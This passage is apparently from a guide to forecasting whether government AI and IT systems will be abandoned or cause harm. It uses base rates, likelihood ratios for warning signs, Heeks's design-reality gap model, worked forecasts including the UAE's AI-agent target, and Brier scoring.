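Hindsight makes the problem worse. An investigator who knows that a project collapsed will look for poor planning and will usually find some, because every project has some. Old computer systems are also on most lists of obstacles, but electronic tax filing became routine in the United States while the Internal Revenue Service still kept taxpayers' accounts on software from the 1960s.

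Jørgensen (2015), in *Suksess og fiasko i offentlige IKT-prosjekter*, a review of research for the Norwegian government, points out that the usual factors in project success and failure have long been known, yet projects still fail. Two reasons he gives are that nobody knows in advance how much skill or management support will be enough, and that organisations overrate their own competence until it is too late. An outsider who reads that a project has "strong leadership" also has difficulty judging whether it is strong enough.

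The best remedy would be to record the warning signs for a large group of projects before anyone knows how they will end. Nobody seems to have done this for government software on a useful scale. Surveys that cover both good and bad projects are the next best option.

### Signs with comparison data

For *Benefits management and agile practices in software projects*, Holgeid and Jørgensen asked 71 Norwegian software professionals about one recently completed project each. About half of the projects were public. The respondents rated the benefits to the client from very low to very high and reported how far the project had followed certain practices. The published rankings let a reader calculate how often a project that followed a practice would score higher than one that didn't, counting ties as half. A result of 50% would mean the practice had no connection with the benefits.

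| Practice | Projects with it | Projects without it | Chance that a project with it scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the benefits afterwards | 40 | 16 | 80% |
| Clear responsibility for achieving the benefits | 42 | 25 | 73% |
| Checking on benefits during the project | 47 | 21 | 73% |
| Releasing software at least four times a year | 49 | 20 | 72% |
| A plan for achieving the benefits | 52 | 15 | 71% |
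| A business case | 56 | 13 | 55% |

Agencies are more likely to mention a business case than any other document when they announce a project, but it is almost useless as a sign. This may be because people write business cases to get funding. Of the survey respondents who explained why benefits had fallen short, 40% said that someone had deliberately overstated the benefits to win approval. But only 13 projects lacked a business case, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

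The other results probably overstate how much these practices help. The respondents already knew how their projects had turned out, and competent organisations may both follow these practices and succeed for other reasons. Teams with good results may be keener to measure them, which would explain part of the 80%. The survey also mostly separates very good projects from fairly good ones, because 94% had at least acceptable benefits.

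A 2014 survey that Jørgensen describes allows a rough likelihood ratio for projects that stick to their plan. It asked 80 people how much needs, requirements or solutions had changed during their last completed project because of outside events or learning. Of the projects that had changed a lot, 67% successfully delivered their benefits, compared with 21% of those that had changed little or not at all and 36% of all projects. The odds of falling short were therefore 79 to 21 (3.8) for projects that stuck to their plan and 64 to 36 (1.8) overall, which gives a ratio of about 2.1. In this survey the lack of change was the warning sign, although outsiders tend to read a change of plan as a sign of trouble.

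According to Jørgensen, projects costing more than 100 million kroner (about $13 million at the time) fail two to three times as often as small and medium ones, and a project ten times as large as another has twice the risk on average.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that 41% of data management projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of all public IT projects, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2. Among standard software projects, which buyers often regard as the safe choice, 24% went that far over budget, a ratio of 1.4.

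None of these studies measured abandonment, and Jørgensen found only a weak correlation (0.2) between keeping to budget and delivering benefits. A sign of one kind of trouble may therefore be of little use in predicting another.

### Six signs of abandonment

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) is a current British list to compare with the signs below. It advises the committees that oversee risk in public bodies and draws on the auditors' findings, government guidance and lessons from earlier digital programmes. It touches on all six signs but, like most such lists, gives no figures for how often successful systems show them.

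When an agency has chosen the technology before the problem, its announcement or tender usually names the technology and describes the task vaguely. When Groningen put its voucher scheme out to tender without asking for blockchain, a conventional system won. The auditors advise organisations to understand the need before they pick a solution. They also accept "blue-sky" experiments, and warn that judging these by the value-for-money tests for established software sets them up to fail. Such an experiment may be worth running even if it is unlikely to reach regular use.

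The most useful warning sign is probably the lack of an operating budget after the pilot. An outsider can look for the system in the agency's next budget and check when the supplier's contract ends. Many of the UN Development Programme's blockchain projects stalled after testing because they lacked money or support. Announced funding plans can change, however. GOV.UK Verify ran for three years after its public money was supposed to stop.

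An outsider should also be able to find a named owner in the service that will use the system. An owner in the innovation team doesn't count, since that team will move on. In Britain, a good place to start is the records that central government bodies must publish on algorithmic tools used in decisions. Elsewhere, an outsider can ask the agency. The Norwegian result on clear responsibility supports this sign, though only for benefits.

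Some systems need many organisations to join before anyone benefits. Sweden's land registry trial and Verify both had this problem. Forecasters can check for it by listing the bodies that must take part and counting how many have signed up. Apart from the figures on size, the evidence consists of case histories.

Unready data and old core systems are easy to find in audit reports or in contract notices for cleaning up records. The National Audit Office describes overestimating data readiness as a "recurring cause of failure", and poor data ended Hackney's child-abuse model and the Medguard project. But most large agencies, including successful ones, have untidy data and old systems. It is more useful to check whether the team has tried the tool on the live records it will have to use.

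A missing evaluation plan is harder to interpret. An outsider can check for a plan by seeing whether the agency published, before the trial, what result would make it stop. Evaluation had the strongest link with benefits in the Norwegian survey, but it can also shorten a system's life. Amsterdam closed Smart Check because it had measured the results properly, while an unmeasured tool can run for years without anybody noticing that it doesn't work. This sign is best left out of forecasts of whether a system will survive.

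The shares in this table are guesses informed by the cases and the comparison data. Because this evidence is weak, most of the ratios are close to 1.

| Sign | Abandoned systems with it | Lasting systems with it | Multiply odds of abandonment by, if present | If clearly absent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operating budget after the pilot | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.4 | Case histories |
| Many organisations needed at once | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.75 | Case histories; comparison data on size |
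| Technology chosen before the problem | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.7 | Case histories |
| No named service owner | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.7 | Comparison data on benefits |
| Unready data or old core systems | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.5 | Case histories; comparison data on cost |
| No evaluation plan | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 | Comparison data on benefits |

### When several signs appear together

Multiplying the ratios is right only if the signs are independent, and they usually aren't. An agency that hasn't budgeted for a system probably hasn't appointed an owner either.

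Suppose two warning signs each occur in 80% of failures and 50% of successes. If the signs were independent, seeing both would multiply the odds of failure by 2.56 and raise a 30% chance of failure to 52%. But if, among projects with one sign, 90% of failures and 85% of successes also have the other, the second sign multiplies the odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or 1.06. Seeing both then raises the chance of failure to 42%, compared with 41% for one sign alone.

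No data exist on how warning signs overlap, so a forecaster needs a rule of thumb. A reasonable one is to multiply the odds of abandonment by the full ratio for the strongest sign and the square root of the ratio for the next strongest, and to ignore the others. For example, a pilot run by the agency that would use it has about a 50% chance of reaching regular use. If it has no operating budget and no named owner, the odds of abandonment rise from 1 to 2.3 × √1.7, or about 3, and the chance of regular use drops to 25%.

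Forecasters should also leave out any warning sign they already used to choose the reference class. Prototypes from central innovation teams start at 20% instead of 50% largely because no department has agreed to own or fund them. Counting the missing owner and budget again would make the forecast too pessimistic.

### Heeks's design–reality gap model

Richard Heeks, who also produced the best-known estimate of e-government failure rates, devised the only ready-made instrument for scoring a project's risk. He argues that every design contains assumptions about the agency that will use the system, such as what its staff can do and what its managers want. The further these assumptions are from the agency as it is now, the more the agency has to change and the more likely the project is to fail.

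The model compares design with reality on seven dimensions, which have the acronym ITPOSMO. A scorer gives each one a number from 0 (no gap) to 10 (a complete mismatch). Gusman and Kusuma (2023), in *GAP Analysis of E-Government Implementation in Indonesia*, applied it to a local finance system in Kampar, a district on Sumatra, using interviews and observation:

| Dimension | What the scorer compares | Kampar's score | Main gap |
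|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Information the design needs and information the agency uses | 5 | Limited public access to the data |
| Technology | Equipment required and equipment in place | 3 | No local network, so staff went online through mobile phones |
| Processes | Work steps required and current steps | 3 | Few payments were electronic |
| Objectives and values | What the people involved must want and what they do want | 3 | Little information reached the public |
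| Staffing and skills | Numbers and skills required and those available | 4 | The design called for computing graduates, and the office had none |
| Management systems and structures | Organisation required and current organisation | 3 | The head of staffing did the planning |
| Other resources | Time and money required and available | 1 | Strong official commitment |

The scorer adds up the seven numbers and looks up the total, here 22, in Heeks's bands:

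| Total | Likely outcome if nobody closes the gaps |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | Success |
| 15–28 | Possible partial failure |
| 29–42 | Possible total failure, or a partial one |
| 43–56 | Total failure quite likely |
| 57–70 | Total failure almost certain |

*Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* (Heeks, 2003) describes three situations that tend to produce large gaps. A hard–soft gap arises when designers assume an office works like a rational machine, but politics, emotions and habit shape what people do there. A private–public gap arises when an agency adopts a system designed for companies. A country gap arises when an agency imports a system from a place with different infrastructure and attitudes. For example, a benefits office that buys an AI assistant designed for sales teams has a private–public gap.

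The scoring has obvious weaknesses. All seven dimensions count equally, so a project with no money (10 for resources) and no other gaps scores 10 in total and falls in the success band. The bands cut the scale into five nearly equal parts, so they were probably not derived from the results of real projects. Scores also depend on the scorer. Gusman and Kusuma gave information the largest gap in Kampar, although they wrote that the information the design required did not differ significantly from what the office used. An educator's question on the page for Heeks's working paper on the model raises the deeper problem of whether a project has just one design and one reality. A minister, a supplier and a clerk would probably describe both differently.

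There is little evidence that the model can predict anything. Heeks tested it on six case studies from South Asia, Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. If three had succeeded and three had failed, random scores would still have perfectly separated the successes from the failures one time in 20. A scorer who knows the outcome is also likely to be influenced by it. Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, applied the model to a land information system in an Ethiopian city while the project was still under way. They found the most serious gaps in management, staffing and objectives, and based an action plan on them. This is a sensible use of the model, but it can't test the prediction, because a plan that works prevents the predicted failure. *Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large Indian systems, considers the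 gap analysis useful but inadequate for such complex projects, and proposes also analysing the groups that supply and use each service.

Nobody seems to have scored a large group of projects before launch and compared the totals with the outcomes. Until someone does, a very high or very low total should change the odds by a factor of 1.5 at most. The individual scores are more useful as a guide to what to ask in an interview, and a gap of 8 or more on one dimension deserves attention whatever the total.

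### Six signs of harm

The evidence for signs of harm comes mainly from Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's MiDAS, Indiana's welfare automation and the Post Office's Horizon system. All five were disasters, so this evidence has the same weakness as the lists of causes. A few comparisons are more convincing than the lists because they hold the technology or the agency constant.

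One warning sign is that the agency puts the burden of proof on the citizen. Anyone can check for this by reading whether the letter people receive says that a debt stands unless they disprove it. All five agencies did this in some form, but that doesn't mean every harmful system has the sign. If only 55% had it, five in a row would still occur about 5% of the time (0.55^5). In India's biometric reforms, many genuine recipients lost out in Jharkhand, which made people pass a biometric check, while the poor were no worse off in Andhra Pradesh, which did not.

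Adverse decisions without effective human review are harder to spot, because nearly every agency says that staff make the final decision. Forecasters can learn more from how often staff reject the software's suggestions and how many cases they handle. Someone who reviews 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over two minutes for each. The best comparison comes from Michigan, where software alone made about 77% of the fraud findings later judged wrong and 32% of those that were right, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio applies to individual findings, not whole systems, and the cases that staff handled may have been different to begin with. Staff were also involved in some of the wrong findings.

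A legal right to appeal is workable only if the notice explains the decision, the deadline is realistic, and a ruling for one person changes the treatment of others. Indiana's supreme court found that the state's notices did not adequately explain its decisions. Australia's agency corrected individual debts after tribunal rulings but kept using the same method. An outsider can test whether appeals are workable by reading a notice, ringing the helpline and asking how many appeals succeed.

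Budget papers show whether a government has booked savings before testing a system. Australia included the savings from income matching in its May 2015 budget, more than a year before the online system opened, which gave officials a financial reason to keep averaging incomes. The royal commission's account makes this the clearest case, though there may be others. Governments also commonly book savings early in projects that turn out to be harmless. The National Audit Office notes that promises of large savings from AI have not yet been met in government or business.

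In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, managers did not act on warnings from insiders, but outsiders rarely learn of such warnings in time. The most likely sources are trade unions, former employees and evidence to parliamentary committees.

Legal advice is mostly confidential, but an agency may be willing to say whether and when it asked for any. Robodebt went ahead against legal advice, whereas some Dutch public bodies dropped AI experiments because of the legal advice they received. Lists of failures miss cases where an agency followed good advice early, because no scandal resulted.

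| Sign of harm | Multiply odds of harm by, if an outsider sees it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the citizen | 3 | All five cases; contrast between two Indian states |
| No effective human review | 2 | Comparison within Michigan's system |
| No workable appeal | 2 | Case histories |
| Savings booked before testing | 1.5 | One clear case |
| Staff warnings ignored | 4 | Inquiries in three countries |
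| Legal advice not sought or suppressed | 4 | One clear case |

These ratios are judgements too. The absence of a warning sign is reassuring when anyone can check for it. If an agency has to prove a debt before it takes any money, the odds of serious harm might fall to a third of what they were. A lack of reports about ignored warnings should barely change the forecast. Suppose such warnings exist in 60% of harmful systems and 10% of harmless ones, and the public hears of one in ten in time. Then 94% of harmful systems and 99% of harmless ones will appear free of the sign, so the odds of harm fall by only 5%.

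The same rule for combining signs raises the forecast from the 7% base rate to about 24% for a national system that can stop payments, puts the burden of proof on the citizen and has no effective review. With only five cases, it would be hard to justify multiplying the odds by more than 10, even when every sign is present. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises the 7% base rate to 43%, and the 1% for a typical system that affects entitlements to about 9%.

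The audit office's guide covers these signs in much less detail than those of abandonment. It includes human oversight, bias testing and the legal basis for using data, but none of its suggested questions are about appeals, the burden of proof or what happens to staff warnings. It does add that pilots drifting into live use without proper controls are a sign worth watching for. An outsider can spot this when a "trial" has no end date and its results already affect real people.

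## Three forecasts worked from start to finish

Two of the forecasts below are for hypothetical systems: a ministry's summarising tool and a model that picks benefit claims for fraud investigation. The other is for a real promise by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to move half of its government to AI agents by 2028. All three start from the base rates for AI and then adjust for warning signs.

### A ministry's own tool for summarising documents

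A ministry has built an assistant that summarises documents, and about 3,000 officials have used it in their ordinary work since 1 December 2026. The ministry pays for it from its operating budget. The innovation team that built it still runs it, and nobody in the offices that use it is responsible for it. The ministry has also begun buying licences for a commercial assistant.

The question is whether staff will still use this tool in their ordinary work on 1 December 2029. A renamed or rebuilt version counts as the same tool if users' accounts and saved documents carry over. Without that clause, a forecaster would have to record the British trade department's copy of Redbox as closed, although staff still use it as DBT Assist. The ministry's written reply determines the answer. Its published record of the tool is only a fallback, because a record can stay online after a tool closes. In Britain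 such a record should exist, because departments have had to comply with a transparency standard for algorithmic tools since February 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

General assistants that agencies build themselves have a 35% chance of lasting five years. If the yearly closure rate is constant, the chance of lasting three years is 0.35^(3/5), or 53%. The weakest systems usually close early, so 50% is a better starting point for a three-year forecast.

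The missing owner multiplies the odds of abandonment by 1.7. The operating budget doesn't lower them, because every system in regular use has one by definition. The commercial licences are not on the list of warning signs, but the history of Redbox suggests that they matter. DSIT's *Redbox*, the science and technology department's official record of the tool, explains that departments had no access to Copilot or ChatGPT when the team built it. That reason for having Redbox disappeared once departments could buy such products. The 35% base rate already reflects competition in general, so a further ratio of 1.5 seems enough for a ministry that is already buying a rival.

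Under the rule for combining signs, the odds of abandonment rise from 1 to 1.7 × √1.5, or about 2.1, which leaves a 32% chance that the tool is still in use. The evidence is too rough to justify the second digit, so the forecast is 30%.

A separate question covers the task: "On 1 December 2029, will at least a quarter of the ministry's office staff use an AI tool it provides to summarise documents at least once a month?" An agency has a 90% chance of still paying for some AI assistant after five years, which implies 94% after three (0.9^(3/5)). But an agency can pay for licences that few people use, and some staff refuse to use AI. Horton reports that some employees of Britain's tax authority objected to it on philosophical grounds or because of stories in the media. The forecast for the task is therefore lower, at 90%.

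If the ministry's own tool survives, staff will almost certainly be using a tool to summarise documents. The most likely outcome, at about 60%, is therefore that the ministry drops its tool and staff use another one. That figure is the 90% chance that staff use some tool for the task minus the 30% chance that the ministry's own tool survives.

Specialising would improve the tool's chances. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe how the trade department moved from a general chat window to tools for particular jobs, such as checking drafts of advice to ministers and finding information about companies in internal databases. If the ministry did the same, the commercial assistant would no longer compete directly with its tool, and the forecast would rise to 37%. If it also named an owner in an office that uses the tool, the forecast would return to 50%.

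If staff are still using the tool on 1 December 2027 and nothing else has changed, the forecast should also rise to 45%, which is the chance that it lasts the other two years (0.3^(2/3)). If the ministry announces a closing date before December 2029, the forecast should drop to about 5% rather than zero, because closures can be delayed, as GOV.UK Verify's was.

### A model that selects benefit claims for fraud investigation

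On 1 January 2027 a national welfare ministry starts using an AI model that scores every claim for a benefit. Staff investigate the claims with the highest scores and warn these claimants by letter that payments will stop unless proof of entitlement arrives within 14 days.

Two questions have the same closing date, 31 December 2031:

1. Will a court, a regulator or a minister order the ministry to stop using the model? A suspension of six months or more counts. A minister's order counts only if the published reasons concern legality, accuracy or the treatment of claimants, because otherwise every routine replacement would count. Keeping the model but using its scores differently does not count.
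2. Will a court, official inquiry, national auditor, ombudsman or regulator find that the model wrongly cost at least 1,000 people money or benefits?

The base rate of harm for a national system that can stop payments is 7%, or odds of 0.075. The letter puts the burden of proof on the claimant, which multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 18%. No information is available about staff warnings or legal advice, so neither changes the forecast.

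That 18% is for the system's whole life, but the question covers only five years. In four of the five large scandals, from Robodebt to Horizon, the first official finding came within five years of launch, though only barely in two of them. If 60% of findings arrive in time, the forecast is 0.18 × 0.6, or about 11%.

An outside authority might stop the model in two ways, the first of which is a response to serious harm. In two of the four cases with a finding inside five years, Indiana and Australia, political leaders also ended the practice within that time. Michigan's agency changed course itself while it faced a lawsuit, and the Dutch practice lasted longer. The probability that an authority stops the model because of serious harm is therefore about 0.11 × 0.5, or 5.5%.

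An authority might also stop the model without any finding of serious harm, as the court did with the Dutch system SyRI. Two reference classes fit a national benefit model about equally well. Local bodies' risk scoring has a 45% chance of ending within five years, and national tax scoring and record matching has a 20% chance, for an average of 33%. Among the 61 cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues collected, at most 18 (30%) involved a lawsuit, a formal complaint or political intervention. Researchers hear about such endings more often than quiet ones, so 20% is a fairer estimate of their share. This route adds 0.33 × 0.2, or between 6% and 7%.

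The sum is about 12%, but it counts some cases of harm twice, so the forecast is a 10% chance that an outside authority stops the model, compared with 11% for an official finding of serious harm. Both probabilities are this low, despite the technology's bad reputation, because official action is slow. SyRI, Chicago's list of likely shooters and the Dutch childcare risk model each lasted more than five years.

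| What an outsider learns | Official finding of harm | Outside authority stops the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 11% | 10% |
| Staff accept nearly every flag without checking | 15% | 12% |
| The ministry now has to prove an overpayment before it stops money | 2% | 7% |

Smaller errors are nearly certain, so an 11% forecast of a serious official finding doesn't mean the model is 89% likely to be harmless.

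### Half of the UAE's government on AI agents by April 2028

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a plan to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

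In May 2026 the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office. In June it gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to build their own, according to Middle East AI News. On 25 November the cabinet approved a detailed strategy and a shared technical platform, FedAI, which 17 companies and organisations had joined by 27 November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) also lists targets for training 80,000 employees and cutting the time that government operations take by at least half. None of these reports gives the share of services that agents already handle.

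The promise sets a date and a percentage but doesn't fix what the percentage applies to. The April text covers sectors, services and operations. A later cabinet decision covers "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations and has teams in each ministry set their own targets and indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, spoke of half of federal services "in the coming two years", according to خليل (2026), *عمر العلماء*, in the newspaper *Emarat Al Youm*. Counted from that interview, the deadline would be October 2028.

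The UAE has handled a similar target before. In May 2013 Sheikh Mohammed gave departments two years to move their services to mobile phones and promised a "farewell ceremony" for officials who failed. On the deadline he announced that 41 federal bodies had moved 96.3% of the 337 "most important" everyday services, according to Gulf News' *UAE Government officially paperless*. But the initiative was meant to cover more than 2,000 government services, according to Gulf News' *Government must go to people*. Close to the deadline the health ministry had moved only 60% of its services and expected to finish by the end of 2015, according to the UAE Government. The government also admitted in its official report that few people used some of the new services.

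A blockchain target matches the wording even more closely. In 2018, the UAE Government's *Emirates Blockchain Strategy 2021* set a target of moving 50% of government transactions to blockchain by 2021. Zawya's *Smart Dubai is developing 30 blockchain projects* gives the target as 50% of "applicable" transactions, the same qualification Dubai used in its own blockchain promise. The government does not seem to have published a result.

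Officials can choose what to count, so a forecaster needs one question about what the government will announce and another about what outsiders can verify.

The announcement question is: "By 31 May 2028, will the UAE government state that it has met the 50% target?" Eight past targets can serve as the class. Four are British and American: a quarter of dealings with the British government possible electronically, all British central services online, all English council services online, and payment cards for food stamps in every American state. Governments could claim success on time for the first three of these. The other four are from the UAE:

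- Federal mobile services by 2015, announced as met on the day.
- Dubai's blockchain plan for 2020, announced as met with 9 of 24 uses unfinished.
- Dubai's paperless government, announced about a year late.
- Half of federal transactions on blockchain by 2021, with no result published.

Governments could therefore claim success on time for five of the eight, or 63%. The 95% interval runs from about 30% to 86%, so the class gives only a rough starting point. Ministers' own assessments depend on this target, and ministers can define the measure, which might raise the odds by a factor of 1.5. The October restatement suggests that the deadline may slip, which might lower them by a factor of 1.3. The starting odds of 1.67 become 1.67 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or 1.9, which gives a forecast of 65%. With a deadline at the end of 2028, the forecast would be about 80%.

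The verification question is whether, by 31 May 2028, the UAE government will publish a list of its federal services showing that agents take ordinary requests from application to decision in at least half of them. If it publishes no such list, the answer is no. There is perhaps a 40% chance that it publishes a list showing which services work this way, because the UAE publishes many achievements but seldom the full set of cases behind a percentage. If it does, there is perhaps a 25% chance that the list shows at least half of services meeting the test. That is slightly above the one in five targets that governments strictly met on time, because half is easier to reach than all. The forecast is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%.

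The target's difficulty depends heavily on how many services count. If the government still has about 2,000 services, agents must take on 1,000 of them in the 17 months after early December 2026, or about 59 a month. If only the 337 most important ones count, agents must take on 169, or 10 a month. Agents in late 2026 are capable enough for many routine applications, so the harder work is likely to be connecting them to registers, changing the rules and deciding who answers for mistakes. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each have a higher target of 75% in two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

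An early test of the forecast will be whether the government starts rolling out mira, an AI assistant for public services including passport renewals and residency papers, in March 2027 as planned. All government services are due to join it by the end of that year (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). Suppose the chance of an on-time start is 80% if the government goes on to announce success by May 2028, and 50% if it does not. An on-time start would then raise the 65% forecast to 75%, and a late one would lower it to 43%.

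### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

score = (probability given − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the example below, the results are imaginary. The base-rate column uses the starting probabilities before any adjustment for the particular system.

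| Question | Result | Final forecast | Score | Base rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's own tool still in use | No | 30% | 0.090 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Staff summarise with some AI tool | Yes | 90% | 0.010 | 94% | 0.004 |
| Official finding of serious harm | No | 11% | 0.012 | 4% | 0.002 |
| UAE announces success on time | Yes | 65% | 0.123 | 63% | 0.137 |
| Average | | | 0.059 | | 0.098 |

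The adjusted forecasts did better here, but almost all of the difference comes from the ministry's tool. If that tool had survived, its adjusted forecast would have scored 0.49, and the adjusted forecasts would have averaged 0.159, worse than the base rates' 0.098. A forecaster needs dozens of resolved questions before concluding that the adjustments help.

Rare harms are even harder to score. If 1% of systems cause serious harm, someone who always answers 0% gets an average score of 0.0100, and someone who always answers 1% gets 0.0099. No realistic number of forecasts could tell the two forecasters apart. A better test is to add up the probabilities across many systems and compare the total with the number of harms. If a forecaster gives 200 systems a 1% chance each, about two should cause serious harm, and ten would show that the forecasts were much too low.

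### When to update and where to look

It helps to review a forecast on fixed dates, such as every six months, and in between only when something on a prepared list happens. Otherwise every launch event and critical article will tempt the forecaster to change the number.

| When | Source | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Whether people can use mira | UAE announces success by May 2028 | 65% to 75% if on time, 43% if late |
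| Every spring | US federal AI inventory | Survival of any deployed AI system | Recalculate the yearly retirement rate |
| Each annual budget | The ministry's spending plans and contract notices | Summarising tool | 30% to about 15% if the ministry leaves it out |
| Any time | Court lists and regulators' announcements | Outside authority stops the benefit model | 10% to about 25% if someone sues |
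| Each anniversary | The calendar | Any survival question | Drop the years already survived |

The adjustments for the budget and the lawsuit are judgements. A lawsuit filed closer to the closing date should change the forecast less, since the case against SyRI took almost two years to reach a ruling. A claim filed in 2031 would probably come too late to affect a question that closes that December.

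### Earlier forecasts and live ones

Few past forecasts about government technology gave both a date and a probability. *Deep Shift*, a 2015 World Economic Forum report, came close. It asked more than 800 executives and experts when they expected certain technical milestones, and 73% expected some government to collect tax through a blockchain by 2025. Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin from November 2018, so the prediction probably came true. If the 73% is treated as a probability, its Brier score is a respectable 0.07. But the forecast didn't cover whether the practice would last. Very few businesses used Ohio's option, a payment company converted the bitcoin into dollars, and the state suspended it within a year.

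In the same survey, 83% of respondents expected a government to replace its census with big-data sources by 2025. If official registers count as big data, this had happened decades before the survey, because Denmark has drawn its census from them since 1981. If "big data" means something like mobile phone records, it had probably not happened by the end of 2025.

In June 2025 the research company Gartner predicted that organisations would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it is close to the ordinary retirement rate for government AI of all kinds. American agencies retired about 18% of their traceable AI use cases in one year, and at that rate 39% would be gone in two and a half years (1 − 0.82^2.5). The forecast has not yet come due, and it will be difficult to score because nobody has published a list of the projects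 it covers.

Public forecasting sites seem to have few questions about whether a named agency will keep a named AI system, but forecasters can write new ones from official statements. The British government has been testing an AI assistant, developed with Anthropic, for its website GOV.UK. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records a minister's answer in March that the pilot would end soon and then be evaluated. A forecaster could ask whether the public will be able to use the assistant outside a trial by the end of 2028. Pilots run by the agency that would use the system have a 50% chance of reaching regular use. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since announced that the responsible department will be split among three others, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. If this left the assistant without an owner, the chance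 would be 37%. A new owner may well emerge, so about 45% seems reasonable.

Dubai has also promised to bring all its services for individuals and businesses onto one digital platform by April 2027, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities*. The federal deadline is a year later.

### Common mistakes

Most of these mistakes are easy to spot in a written forecast, and a colleague who hasn't worked on it will usually find them faster than its author.

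| Mistake | How it appears in a forecast |
|---|---|
| No way to settle the question | "The tool will soon be obsolete", with no date or source |
| Words in place of a probability | "There is a real risk that the project will fail" |
| Starting from the system's own plan | Several paragraphs on its features and supporters before any past cases, or none at all |
| Confusing a product with its function | "Officials will always need summaries, so the tool will last" |
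| Treating a yearly rate as a long-run one | "Only 14% of systems are retired, so 86% will survive" |
| Calculating a rate from failures alone | "Most cancelled systems faced protests, so protests usually lead to cancellation" |
| Counting the same evidence twice | A missing owner appears as the reason for the reference class and again as a warning sign |
| Taking silence as safety | "No harm has been reported", with no mention of whether anyone looked |
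| Accepting an announcement as the result | The only source for "target met" is the government that set the target |
| Failing to update for time | The same 30% in 2027, 2028 and 2029, although the tool is still running |
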